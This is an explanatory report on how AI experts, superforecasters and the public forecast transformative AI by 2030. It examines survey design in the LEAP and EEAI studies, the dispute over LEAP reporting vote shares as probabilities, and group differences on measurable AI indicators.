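# Expert, superforecaster and public forecasts of transformative AI by 2030, and how far question framing explains their differences

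## The event, the three groups and what a framing effect is

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence (AI) that would affect society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Leaders of AI companies tend to expect very powerful systems within a few years, while many researchers think decades are more likely. Researchers collect forecasts mostly from three groups: AI experts, the general public, and "superforecasters", who have a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. These groups give different probabilities, in part perhaps because their members expect different things. Some of the difference may also come from the wording or format of the questions, which can shift the probability people state and may shift one group's answers more than another's.

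### The event and its proxies

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI in 2016 as future AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) compared this with three later definitions, found all four somewhat ambiguous, and proposed three levels instead. Narrowly transformative AI irreversibly changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI changes most important aspects of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI changes the basic measures of human progress, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Karnofsky's definition matches the radical level, so a respondent who takes "transformative" to mean a change like electricity is forecasting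 an event with a much lower threshold than his.

Survey designers avoid the ambiguity by asking about something more concrete. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at AI conferences in 2018 and deliberately kept the term out of the questionnaire. They asked when AI systems could feasibly do 50, 90 or 99 per cent of the tasks that humans are paid to do. The median respondent expected an even chance of reaching those levels in 10, 25 and 50 years respectively. Raising the threshold from 50 to 99 per cent of tasks therefore added 40 years to the median forecast.

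AI may also be able to transform society some time before it does so. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *My AI Opinions* calls the time between AI that could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them the "diffusion gap", and puts only a 50 per cent chance on it being shorter than ten years. Because 2030 is so close, a question about what AI can do by then could easily have a different answer from a question about how it has changed society.

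Four kinds of proxy recur in the forecasting literature.

| Proxy | What has to be true | Physical work | Wide use required |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Included | No |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI), in one demanding version | A system on the market outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Excluded | No |
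| Rapid scenario for 2030 | AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, as cheaply and reliably as humans do them | Included | No |
| Growth threshold | The economy grows far faster than it has in recent history | Not specified | Yes, in practice |

HLMI comes from the AI Impacts surveys, which have polled AI researchers since 2016. The AGI definition in the table comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which reports a wave of the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of all three groups. Other definitions of AGI differ. The forecasting site Metaculus uses four conditions, which 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises for requiring robotic skills that remote work does not need and for leaving out long-running independent work and new scientific insight. A system could meet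 all four conditions and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

The rapid scenario is the fastest of three descriptions of AI in 2030. It appears in both LEAP and the EEAI survey, which is reported in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). In the EEAI version, autonomous AI researchers compress years of work into months or days, AI outperforms every freelance software engineer and paralegal, and robots can help in any home or factory. AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario and an effective collaborator in the moderate one. Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios describe what AI can do, even if regulation or social norms delay its adoption.

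HLMI is the strictest of the capability proxies on breadth, since "every task" includes manual work and allows no exceptions. The AGI definition leaves out manual work and allows some failures and extra cost, though it requires a very high standard in every office occupation. The rapid scenario includes robots but requires only "most" tasks. It is also easier to meet than its text suggests, because respondents forecast which description a panel will pick as the best overall match. A 2030 in which AI lacks some of the listed abilities could therefore still count as rapid.

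Growth thresholds are demanding in a different way, because firms have to put AI to work before output rises. How much capable AI would raise growth is also disputed. Karger and colleagues asked economists to assume that the rapid scenario comes true, and the median economist still expected the US economy to grow by only about 3.3 per cent a year up to 2030 and 3.5 per cent in the late 2040s. In a model by Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), an "extreme" scenario in which AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 raises growth to 15 per cent a year. So the proxies cannot be ordered so that meeting each one implies meeting the one below. If the economists are right, the probability of the rapid scenario probably overstates the chance of transformative AI by 2030, since the capabilities could arrive without anything like a new industrial revolution. For readers who expect capable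 AI to spread quickly, that probability is a closer proxy.

### Who belongs to each group

Survey organisers decide who counts as an expert when they choose whom to invite, and their criteria differ. The team behind the latest AI Impacts survey wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. About 10 per cent replied, and the analysis included 1,580 responses. The organisers suspect that the sample contains too few people from the companies building the most advanced models, because those companies publish less and less at such venues.

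Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), instead looked for people policymakers would be likely to consult. Their 339 experts comprised 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. In the EEAI survey, Karger and colleagues reported their 69 economists separately and used the label "AI experts" only for 52 people from AI companies and policy institutes. Of the two surveys, only LEAP therefore includes economists in its expert figures.

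It is unclear how much the choice of experts matters. In LEAP, Murphy and colleagues found that differences between their four kinds of expert were small and rarely statistically significant. But Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. In the 2018 conference survey, too, people at a meeting on human-level AI gave earlier dates than people at two general AI conferences. LEAP has the larger sample of recent opinion and the more precise questions, so its result deserves more weight on the outcomes it covers. However, staff of top AI laboratories made up 18 per cent of the people LEAP invited but only 8 per cent of those who responded. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement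 with a strong interest in AI risk, made up 14 per cent of invitees and 28 per cent of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the invited population, and the main results hardly changed. But reweighting can only correct for recorded traits, and people who agree to forecast AI may differ from those who decline in other ways.

Superforecasters have a more exact entry requirement. Most earned the label by finishing in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in a given year of a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Others qualified through strong results on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The tournament questions concerned geopolitics, and the best forecasters stayed accurate over several years, so luck is a poor explanation for their scores. It is less clear whether their skill carries over to AI. 80,000 Hours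 points out that people who forecast near-term current events well may not do as well on long-run, radically new ones, and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, judges that superforecasters underestimated the last 18 months of AI progress more than experts did. The samples are also small, with 60 superforecasters in LEAP and 38 in the EEAI survey.

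"The public" in both surveys means Americans recruited through CloudResearch Connect, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies. For LEAP, Murphy and colleagues began with especially engaged participants from their earlier projects, then sought out more Republicans over 50 and more people whose education ended with high school. They weighted the roughly 1,400 respondents to match the US population on age, gender, race, income, education and party. Karger and colleagues did not weight the EEAI survey's 401 public respondents. Both surveys took much longer than a street poll. The median member of the public spent 29 minutes on each LEAP survey, compared with 44 minutes for experts and 90 for superforecasters, and the EEAI survey took eight hours on average. Weighting can make such a sample match the country's demographics, but its members may still be unusually willing to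 work through numerical questions.

### Reading a group's forecast

A forecast of a future event needs a date, as in "a 15 per cent chance by 2030". If someone gives such a probability for every year, the probabilities form a curve called a cumulative distribution. The curve never falls, because anything that has happened by 2035 has also happened by 2040. The person's median date is the year in which the curve reaches 50 per cent.

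LEAP's AGI question shows how easy it is to misread such a date. The median expert gave an 80 per cent probability that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Conditional on that happening, the median expert put a 25 per cent chance on it happening by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. A person who held exactly these views would therefore put the unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent, and by 2039 at 20 per cent. To get a probability for 2030 from these figures, an analyst has to assume a shape for the early part of the curve.

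The median of a set of forecasts is the middle answer when all are in order. The mean is their sum divided by their number, and a minority of extreme answers can raise or lower it a lot. Portfolio reports that when the AI Impacts team asked researchers for the chance that AI leads to human extinction or a similarly lasting and severe loss of human power, the mean was 18.3 per cent and the median 10 per cent. The interquartile range covers the middle half of the answers and shows how much a group disagrees. For example, the median LEAP expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, but the interquartile range ran from 30 to 81 per cent.

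Murphy and colleagues report medians for most questions and means for the scenarios. They use means there because each respondent divides 100 per cent among the three scenarios, and the means also add up to 100 per cent, while the medians may not. Even so, a mean from one survey does not compare well with a median from another.

### Framing, definition and the gap between groups

Forecasting researchers use the term "framing effect" broadly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, applies it to expert surveys in which different framings produce substantially different results. In this broad sense, a framing effect is a change in the answer caused by a question's wording, format, options or order while its subject stays the same. For example, the organisers of the 2016 AI Impacts survey asked half of the participants for the probability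 of HLMI by given years, and the other half for the years in which the probability would reach given levels. Answers in both formats are points on the same probability curve, so a consistent person should produce the same curve either way.

Psychologists often use "framing effect" in a narrower sense, to mean a change in judgement when the same facts are presented as a gain or as a loss. For example, a surgeon can tell a patient that 90 in 100 people survive an operation or that 10 in 100 die. A question about when AI will reach some ability usually can't be reworded this way, so the narrow sense covers little of what can go wrong in an AI survey.

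A change of definition, unlike a change of framing, changes the event itself. In October 2026 Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system able to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian press report, reports that 22.3 per cent thought such a system already exists. The sample is small, but even in a large one the contrast with LEAP's median of 2050 would need no psychological explanation, because a system could satisfy the Cybernews definition and fall far short of LEAP's. Two versions of a question differ in definition if some possible state of the world would make one true and the other false, even if they also differ in other ways.

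The test is not always easy to apply. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the date for a 50 per cent chance of HLMI was 2042, while the date for the automation of every occupation was 2098. 80,000 Hours finds this gap hard to understand, since occupations are bundles of tasks, and on that reading it looks like a very large framing effect. But 80,000 Hours also suggests that people may picture a world in which machines do every task better but humans keep certain jobs, such as the priesthood. If so, the two questions describe different events. The survey's organisers say that the cause is unclear and that definitions and the way of asking may both contribute, so it would be a mistake to attribute all 56 years to framing.

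For two groups that answer the same question, a short equation separates belief from framing. Each group's reported probability is what its members believe plus whatever the framing adds or takes away. Subtracting group B from group A gives:

reported gap = (belief in A − belief in B) + (framing effect in A − framing effect in B)

Suppose that groups A and B both believe an event has a 15 per cent chance of happening by 2030, but the question's wording raises group A's answer by 8 percentage points and group B's by 2. Group A reports 23 per cent and group B 17, a gap of 6 points even though they agree. If the wording had raised both answers by 8 points, both would have been too high, at 23 per cent, but the gap would correctly have been zero. Wording can also hide a real disagreement. If group A believes 14 per cent and group B 20, increases of 8 and 2 points bring both answers to 22.

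Asking every group the question in identical words therefore removes any framing effect the groups share from the comparison, but leaves any differential framing effect, meaning one that differs between groups. When the groups answer separate surveys, even the shared effect may not cancel, and any difference in how the surveys define the event adds another term to the equation.

The equation holds exactly for means but not always for medians, because the median of a sum can differ from the sum of the medians. It also assumes that people have a number in mind before anyone asks, which may not be true of someone who has never thought about AI in 2030. For that person, "belief" can only mean their answer to some reference wording of the question, and the framing effect is the difference between that answer and their answer to another wording.

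## What the three groups say about rapid AI progress by 2030

LEAP and the EEAI survey come closest to comparing the three groups like for like. In each survey, experts, superforecasters and members of the public read the same three scenarios for AI in 2030 and answered the same question about them. Yet the median expert in a recent LEAP wave gave the rapid scenario twice the figure that the median EEAI expert did, while the public's median barely differed between the surveys. The wording of the question, which LEAP at first described incorrectly, may partly explain the gap between the experts.

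### The three scenarios

Each scenario describes in several paragraphs what AI systems can do at the end of 2030, covering research, problem-solving, creativity, robotics and "agency" (roughly, handling longer projects without supervision). The examples below come from the EEAI survey. LEAP uses exactly the same wording for the slow scenario.

| Area | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's, but rarely a new and workable solution to a hard problem | Automated labs with human assistants quickly improve solar cells or fusion components | AI researchers produce inventions such as bespoke cancer cures in days, weeks or months |
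| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take an experienced person 8 hours | Almost all of those that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer outperforms AI |
| Writing | Respectable short stories; novels need heavy rewriting | Novels that a mainstream publisher would release after normal editing | Novels that could win a Pulitzer or Booker prize |
| Business tasks | Well-defined assistant's tasks of up to an hour | Operational projects lasting several days | Running a publishing company or film studio as well as a very good chief executive |
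| Cars | No car can drive itself everywhere | Robo-taxis go wherever a human driver can | Robo-taxis are 99.9% safer than human drivers and can also go off-road |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do the same in any US home, as fast as most people | Also fix the plumbing, in any home in the world, faster than most people |

AI counts as being as cheap as people only if its computing costs are no higher than what a suitable professional earned in 2025 for the same working time.

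Choosing the best overall match is hard if progress is uneven. By 2030 AI might outperform every freelance programmer while household robots still can't fix a leaking pipe, and the scenarios include no rule for weighing one against the other. Two people with identical expectations about both could therefore choose different scenarios.

### How the two surveys worked

LEAP began in June 2025 with monthly surveys, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes it as a three-year project. Participants give numerical forecasts and explain them in writing. Murphy and colleagues report that the experts wrote over 460,000 words of explanation in the first three waves. Among the experts, 54 of the 68 economists were professors, and 20 of the 76 industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The scenarios appeared in the first wave, in the summer of 2025, and again in a wave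 that ran from 9 February to 2 March 2026, when about a third fewer experts and half as many members of the public responded.

The EEAI survey ran once, from October 2025 to the end of February 2026. Karger and colleagues asked respondents to forecast growth, employment and inequality, first overall and then under each scenario, and to estimate the probability of each scenario. They wanted to separate disagreement about what AI will be able to do from disagreement about what capable AI would do to the economy.

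The EEAI survey recruited economists who had published on AI or on growth and technology, along with prominent figures such as Nobel laureates and the most highly ranked authors. Industry staff were much harder to recruit. The team sent them about 2,200 invitations, before removing duplicates, and the final sample included 27 industry professionals. The team also sent about 600 invitations to policy researchers, 24 of whom took part. Self-selection is therefore a concern for the survey's "AI experts" too.

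### What the groups answered

In LEAP's first wave, Murphy and colleagues found that the average expert assigned 23 per cent to the rapid scenario and 28 per cent to the slow one. The average member of the public assigned 26 per cent to the rapid scenario, slightly more than the experts, even though the public expected slower progress on most of LEAP's other questions. Superforecasters mostly agreed with experts across the survey and expected slightly less progress where they differed.

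Karger and colleagues later compared their own results with those of LEAP's February 2026 wave. The table gives the median for the rapid scenario in per cent, the interquartile range in brackets, and the number of respondents.

| Group | EEAI, October 2025 to February 2026 | LEAP, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All experts | 10 (5 to 20), n = 121 | 20 (10 to 30), n = 231 |
| – Economists | 10 (7.3 to 20), n = 69 | 20 (10 to 30), n = 54 |
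| – AI experts from industry and policy | 15 (5 to 20), n = 52 | 23 (12 to 30), n = 126 |
| – Computer scientists | No such group | 15 (10 to 25), n = 51 |
| Superforecasters | 10 (5 to 15), n = 38 | 15 (10 to 27.8), n = 55 |
| General public | 19 (5 to 25), n = 401 | 20 (15 to 28.6), n = 706 |

The gaps between the groups differ across the two surveys. In the EEAI survey, the public's median forecast for rapid progress was almost twice the experts', while superforecasters matched the experts. In LEAP, the public and the experts had the same median, and superforecasters were 5 points lower.

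However, the medians exaggerate the EEAI gap. The mean for rapid progress was 14.0 per cent among economists, 16.1 among AI experts, 12.6 among superforecasters and 18.1 among the public. Economists and AI experts together average about 15 per cent, weighted by group size, so the public was only 3 points above the experts on the mean, compared with 9 on the median. Forecasters tend to give round numbers such as 5, 10 or 20, so a few changed answers can shift the median a long way. LEAP's first-wave means also put the public 3 points above the experts. The public probably gives rapid progress a slightly higher figure than experts do.

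That difference is small next to the disagreement within each group. A quarter of the EEAI survey's public respondents gave the rapid scenario a probability of 5 per cent or less, and another quarter gave it 25 per cent or more. Every group gave the moderate scenario the highest probability, with medians between 45 and 50 per cent in the EEAI survey and between 49 and 55 per cent in LEAP. Economists in the EEAI survey gave moderate and rapid progress a combined probability of 61.4 per cent on average. So most respondents expected AI to improve a great deal by 2030 but doubted that it would surpass people at most work.

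Later LEAP waves add little to these figures. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when a rapid scenario would arrive, but its published summary did not include the answers. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, both published by the institute in 2026, report forecasts that are conditional on the scenarios. For example, the median expert expected 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow. These forecasts show how much people think the scenarios matter, but they don't include new estimates of how likely the scenarios are.

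### A vote share reported as a probability

The 23 per cent from LEAP's first wave comes from a question that asked participants to estimate what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the general level of AI progress. Although participants had not given a probability, Murphy and colleagues wrote in the version of their report released on 10 November 2025 that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of a world most like the rapid scenario. The institute's launch post, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), also presented the figure as a chance.

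The designers asked about the panel because nobody can measure "rapid progress" the way statisticians measure unemployment, and in 2030 people may well disagree about which scenario came true. Forecasting researchers sometimes deal with this problem by settling a forecast according to what a group of people later judges to have happened, a method called intersubjective resolution. The organisers can then score the forecasts and reward accuracy.

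Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a predicted vote share is not a probability. If an election forecaster predicts that a candidate will win 55 per cent of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning may be 70, 80 or 90 per cent, and it can't be worked out from the vote share alone. Similarly, a person who is 51 per cent sure that 30 per cent of panelists will choose "slow" gives the same answer, 30, as one who is 99 per cent sure. Bouchard also complained that the report sometimes dropped the words "best matching", which made it look as though respondents expected the whole scenario to come true.

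The pseudonymous writer titotal took up the point about vote shares in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025), and separated three questions that are easy to confuse:

- **Belief:** What is the probability that progress will be rapid?
- **Winning scenario:** What is the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- **Vote share:** What percentage of panelists will choose "rapid"?

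The LEAP team asked for the vote share. Their report described the winning-scenario question in a footnote and presented the answers as beliefs in the main text.

An example shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 20 per cent chance. She expects 80 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 15 per cent to choose it even if it doesn't. The vote share she should expect is:

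0.20 × 80% + 0.80 × 15% = 16% + 12% = 28%

She still believes rapid progress has a 20 per cent chance. She also gives "rapid" a 20 per cent chance of winning the vote, because an 80 per cent share is certain to win and a 15 per cent share can't win among three options. Reporting her 28 as a probability of rapid progress would overstate her belief by 8 points.

The winning-scenario question can also mislead if the panel might choose the wrong scenario. In one of titotal's examples, a person gives rapid progress a 23 per cent chance. They think the panel has a 90 per cent chance of choosing "rapid" if it happens and a 20 per cent chance if it doesn't, so they should give "rapid" a 36 per cent chance of winning.

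It is possible to work backwards from a vote share to a belief, but only with assumptions about the panel:

belief = (expected vote share − share if not rapid) ÷ (share if rapid − share if not rapid)

If 80 per cent of panelists would choose "rapid" when rapid progress happens and 15 per cent would choose it when it doesn't, LEAP's first-wave average of 23 per cent implies that the panelists' average probability of rapid progress is about 12 per cent. If the whole panel would choose correctly in either case, that probability is 23 per cent. If only 60 per cent would choose "rapid" correctly and 10 per cent would choose it wrongly, it is 26 per cent. As an estimate of that probability, the first-wave average could therefore be too high by a factor of almost two, or slightly too low.

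The panelist's 28 per cent is the best answer only under a particular scoring rule. She thinks the vote share will be either 80 or 15 per cent, with 15 more likely. Her best answer is 28, the probability-weighted average, if the organisers penalise the square of her error, but 15 if they penalise the size of the error. titotal says LEAP uses squared error, but doubts that people worked any of this out in the middle of a long survey.

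The scoring rule also answers part of Bouchard's objection that asking people to predict a panel's verdict can never reveal their own probabilities. Bouchard imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. The true figure will be close to 0 or 100, so Bouchard thought that a person who considers an eruption 51 per cent likely would have to answer 100. But under squared error that person's best answer is about 51, which is also their probability. Such a question can therefore reveal probabilities, provided that respondents know how the organisers will score them and that the panel will be nearly unanimous. The second condition holds much better for eruptions than for "rapid AI progress".

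There is some evidence that participants misread the question. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, said in the comments under Bouchard's post that he had thought he was giving the chance that each scenario would win. The LEAP team had also dropped another question, on students' use of AI, because so many participants misinterpreted it. titotal points out that the scenario question was three and a half pages long, with no reminder at the end of what it asked for. The report itself confused the three questions, so some participants probably did too, and members of the public may have found the distinction particularly hard. The first-wave averages are probably a mixture of beliefs, chances of winning and expected vote shares.

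By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected both the report and the launch post. The report now says that the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. The description is now accurate, but the correction doesn't show which question each participant had in mind.

The institute still defended the design. Ezra Karger, who worked on both surveys, gave titotal the example of Bob, a stubborn panelist who will call progress "rapid" whatever happens. Karger argued that asking Bob what his colleagues will say makes his forecast useful, because it separates his own judgement from the panel's and lets researchers reward him for accuracy. A commenter on titotal's post added that survey researchers often ask about other people's views to get more honest answers. Karger also argued that the report's five main findings rested on many questions,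 so an error in one question had little effect.

Karger is right about the report as a whole, as titotal accepts, but titotal has the better argument on the rapid scenario itself. Two people with completely different beliefs could both answer 50 per cent. One might think that rapid progress is as likely as not and that the panel will judge it correctly, while the other expects the panel to choose at random. titotal proposes asking for the belief directly, even though nobody can score it, and adding a separate question about the panel that researchers can score. LEAP's question about AGI already avoids part of the problem because it asks for the probability of a majority rather than a vote share.

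If the groups expect the panel to behave in the same way, the wording preserves their order and shrinks the gaps between them. With the 80 and 15 per cent from the example, a 3-point gap in vote shares would correspond to a gap of almost 5 points in belief. But the public may have a different opinion of AI experts than the experts themselves do. Suppose a member of the public gives rapid progress a 20 per cent chance, as the expert does, but thinks experts exaggerate, so that 25 per cent of them would choose "rapid" even if it hadn't happened. Her expected vote share is 36 per cent, 8 points higher than the expert's, although they agree about AI. In LEAP's first wave the public was only 3 points above the experts, so a modest difference in trust could account for the whole gap.

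### Whether the slow scenario is slow

Bouchard first objects that the slow scenario already assumes a great deal of progress. In it, AI does half of all day-long freelance software jobs and robots load dishwashers, which Bouchard considers close to AGI. The question has no option for a future in which progress more or less stops. Readers might therefore take fast progress for granted and see the other two scenarios as less extreme than they are. As evidence, Bouchard cites Metaculus, whose users tend to expect fast progress but did not expect a reliable, general household robot until mid-2032.

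Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that people who expected less progress than the slow scenario could still choose it as the "best matching" one, and he trusted the panel to understand that. He said a longer list of scenarios would have made the survey more tiring and the answers worse. He added that some participants had the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, argued that the average expert would have given "slow" more than 28 per cent if most experts had thought the scenario required so much progress. He agreed that the designers could have added an option for less progress than in any of the three scenarios.

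Bouchard answered that results from a single version can't show whether its wording influenced people. If "slow" had received 95 per cent, a defender could have said that respondents weren't influenced by the wording, so almost any result could be used to dismiss the problem. The argument is sound, and only comparing two versions would show whether the wording had an effect. Murphy said the institute was testing the effects of framing within LEAP and would publish the results.

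The evidence that the slow scenario is too fast is weaker. The Metaculus question concerns a reliable and general robot, while the slow scenario requires one that works slowly, in some homes, with occasional human help. Software has also advanced since the argument was made. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR, which measures AI abilities, found in May 2026 that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take human experts about three hours. The slow scenario requires success on only half of eight-hour jobs. METR's tasks are tidier than real freelance work, but this part of the scenario no longer looks hard to achieve by 2030.

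### Why experts gave higher figures in LEAP

The argument about vote shares is also relevant to the gap between the two surveys. Karger and colleagues used the winning-scenario question in the EEAI survey, asking for the probability that each scenario will be "the most commonly selected option among the panel of experts" at the end of 2030. They also told respondents to allow for uncertainty about both how capable AI will be and how much the experts will disagree about it. The EEAI survey started in October 2025, so the team had chosen this wording before anyone publicly criticised LEAP's.

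EEAI respondents also saw preliminary LEAP results at the end of the question, which LEAP's first participants had not seen. In those results, the average expert expected 29.8 per cent of panelists to choose "slow", 47.9 per cent "moderate" and 22.3 per cent "rapid". People without a firm view might well have relied on these numbers, which could help explain why the public's median was as high as 19 per cent, although this is speculation. The numbers can't explain why the experts' median was only 10 per cent, since seeing a figure like 22.3 would be expected to raise their answers.

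Karger and colleagues suggest that the figures in LEAP may be higher because of the mix of people and the timing. Economists made up 57 per cent of the experts in the EEAI survey and 23 per cent in the LEAP comparison. But the proportion of economists can't be the main reason, because the gap appears within each kind of expert. Economists gave the rapid scenario a median of 10 per cent in EEAI and 20 per cent in LEAP, while AI experts gave it 15 per cent and 23 per cent.

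The two surveys may still have attracted different people within each profession. LEAP's economists specialise in AI, while the EEAI team also recruited economists known for other work. The median economist in both surveys expected growth of 2.5 per cent a year to 2030, but this is weak evidence that the samples were alike, because economists who differed a lot about AI would still give almost the same growth forecast. EEAI economists expected growth of 2.6 per cent in the moderate scenario and 3.3 per cent in the rapid one, so moving 10 percentage points of probability from moderate to rapid would raise their overall forecast by only 0.07 percentage points.

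Timing is a less likely explanation. LEAP's February 2026 wave came at the very end of the EEAI survey, so its participants had seen newer AI systems than most EEAI respondents. But LEAP's experts had also given higher figures before the EEAI survey began. Their mean for "rapid" was 23 per cent in summer 2025, compared with about 15 per cent in the EEAI survey. For timing to explain both gaps, experts would have had to become much more doubtful in the autumn and then change their minds again by February.

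The effect of wording is easiest to judge in LEAP's first wave, where participants definitely had to estimate vote shares. Suppose that experts in both surveys had the same beliefs, equal to the EEAI means of about 38 per cent for slow, 47 for moderate and 15 for rapid, and that only 60 per cent of the panel will recognise the scenario that comes true. Suppose the rest will choose a neighbouring scenario, with errors about the moderate one split evenly between slow and rapid. The expected vote shares are then about 32, 49 and 18 per cent, while LEAP's experts gave 28, 49 and 23. Under these assumptions, the wording moves all three figures towards LEAP's but explains less than half of the 8-point difference on the rapid scenario. If 80 per cent of the panel recognised the correct scenario, the expected share for rapid would be only 17 per cent. Wording could explain the whole difference only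 if experts expected the panel to lean towards calling progress rapid.

The role of the wording is less clear in the February 2026 wave. LEAP had used its own vote-share question the year before, but this wave also included the EEAI survey's economic questions, and the scenario question may have come with them. The spread of the answers offers an indirect clue. Asking for vote shares should bring the answers of people who disagree about AI closer together, because everyone expects some panelists to choose each scenario whatever happens. Using the 80 and 15 per cent from the earlier example, two people whose beliefs differ by 20 points would give vote shares only 13 points apart.

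The answers for the slow and moderate scenarios fit this pattern. For "slow", the experts' interquartile range ran from 18 to 60 per cent in the EEAI survey and from 11.5 to 30.9 in LEAP. The public's ran from 20 to 60 in the EEAI survey and from 20 to 35 in LEAP. Every group's range for "moderate" was also narrower in LEAP. But for "rapid", the experts' range was wider in LEAP, at 20 points compared with 15, and the superforecasters' grew from 10 points to almost 18. Vote-share wording shouldn't widen the ranges if everyone has similar expectations of the panel. The widening would make more sense if some LEAP experts really believed more strongly in rapid progress.

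This reading of the spreads is inferred from published summaries, and other explanations are possible. For instance, LEAP's participants had been forecasting together for months and may have moved closer to one another's views on the slow scenario. Wording probably explains some of the difference between the surveys, and who took part probably explains much of the rest. The EEAI means are the better starting point for a 2030 probability, because respondents to that survey were at least giving a probability. Those means are roughly 15 per cent for experts, 13 for superforecasters and 18 for the public.

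## What the same groups say about indicators, dates and impact

LEAP's panel has also forecast many quantities that can later be checked against published data, such as the share of US taxi rides that driverless cars will provide in 2030. On most of these questions, the public expects less AI progress than experts do, so its slightly higher figure for the rapid scenario seems odd. Superforecasters usually agree with experts, and the two groups were even closer by spring 2026.

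### Sixty-eight forecasts with a clear direction

Murphy and colleagues compared the groups on every forecast from LEAP's first three waves in which a higher or lower number clearly means more AI progress. They left out questions such as the future number of white-collar jobs, which fast progress might raise or lower. That left 14 questions, which produced 68 forecasts because most covered several years and many asked for a low, a middle and a high estimate. Forecasters think there is a 25 per cent chance that the true value is below their low estimate, and a 25 per cent chance that it is above their high estimate.

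Murphy and colleagues ran a Mann-Whitney U test for each forecast. The test ranks two groups' answers together from lowest to highest, then checks whether one group's answers rank higher than chance would explain. Because it uses only the ranks, a few extremely large answers can't dominate the result. They counted a difference as real if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5 per cent of the time.

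| Compared with experts | Less progress | No clear difference | More progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 71% | 9% | 21% |
| Superforecasters | 26% | 69% | 4% |

(Rounding keeps the rows from adding up to exactly 100.)

A significance test shows that a difference exists but not how large it is. For that the team used Cliff's delta, which imagines drawing one person at random from each group and comparing their answers:

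delta = (chance that the expert's answer is higher) − (chance that the expert's answer is lower)

The groups' forecasts overlap a great deal. A delta of 0 means that neither group tends to be higher, and a delta of 1 means that every expert is above every member of the other group. Across the 68 forecasts, all scored so that higher means faster progress, delta was 0.16 for experts against the public and about 0.10 for experts against superforecasters. If there are no ties, a delta of 0.16 means that when one expert is paired with one member of the public, the expert expects faster progress in 58 pairs out of 100.

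The percentages in the table make the public and the superforecasters look more different than they are. LEAP has about 1,400 members of the public but only 60 superforecasters, and a test on a small sample misses differences that it would detect in a large one. For example, experts and the public differed significantly in their low estimates for driverless taxis in 2027, with a delta of only 0.085. Experts and superforecasters had a larger delta of 0.14 on AI-discovered drugs in 2027, but it wasn't significant. The 68 forecasts also overlap in topic. Nine are about drug discovery and six are about driverless taxis, so a group that expects less progress on one topic can come out lower in many comparisons at once.

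Three questions about 2030 show how far apart the groups' median estimates were. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems, many of which would take a PhD student several days.

| Forecast for 2030 | Starting level | Median expert | Median member of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| US work hours in which people use generative AI | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| US ride-hailing trips in autonomous vehicles | 0.27% | 20% | 12% |
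| Best AI score on FrontierMath | 19% | 75% | 50% |

The starting level for work hours is the figure LEAP showed participants. The researchers who produced it later revised it to about 4 per cent. Even on this question, where the gap is wide, the public's answer would not have been unusual among the experts, because a quarter of them said 9 per cent or less.

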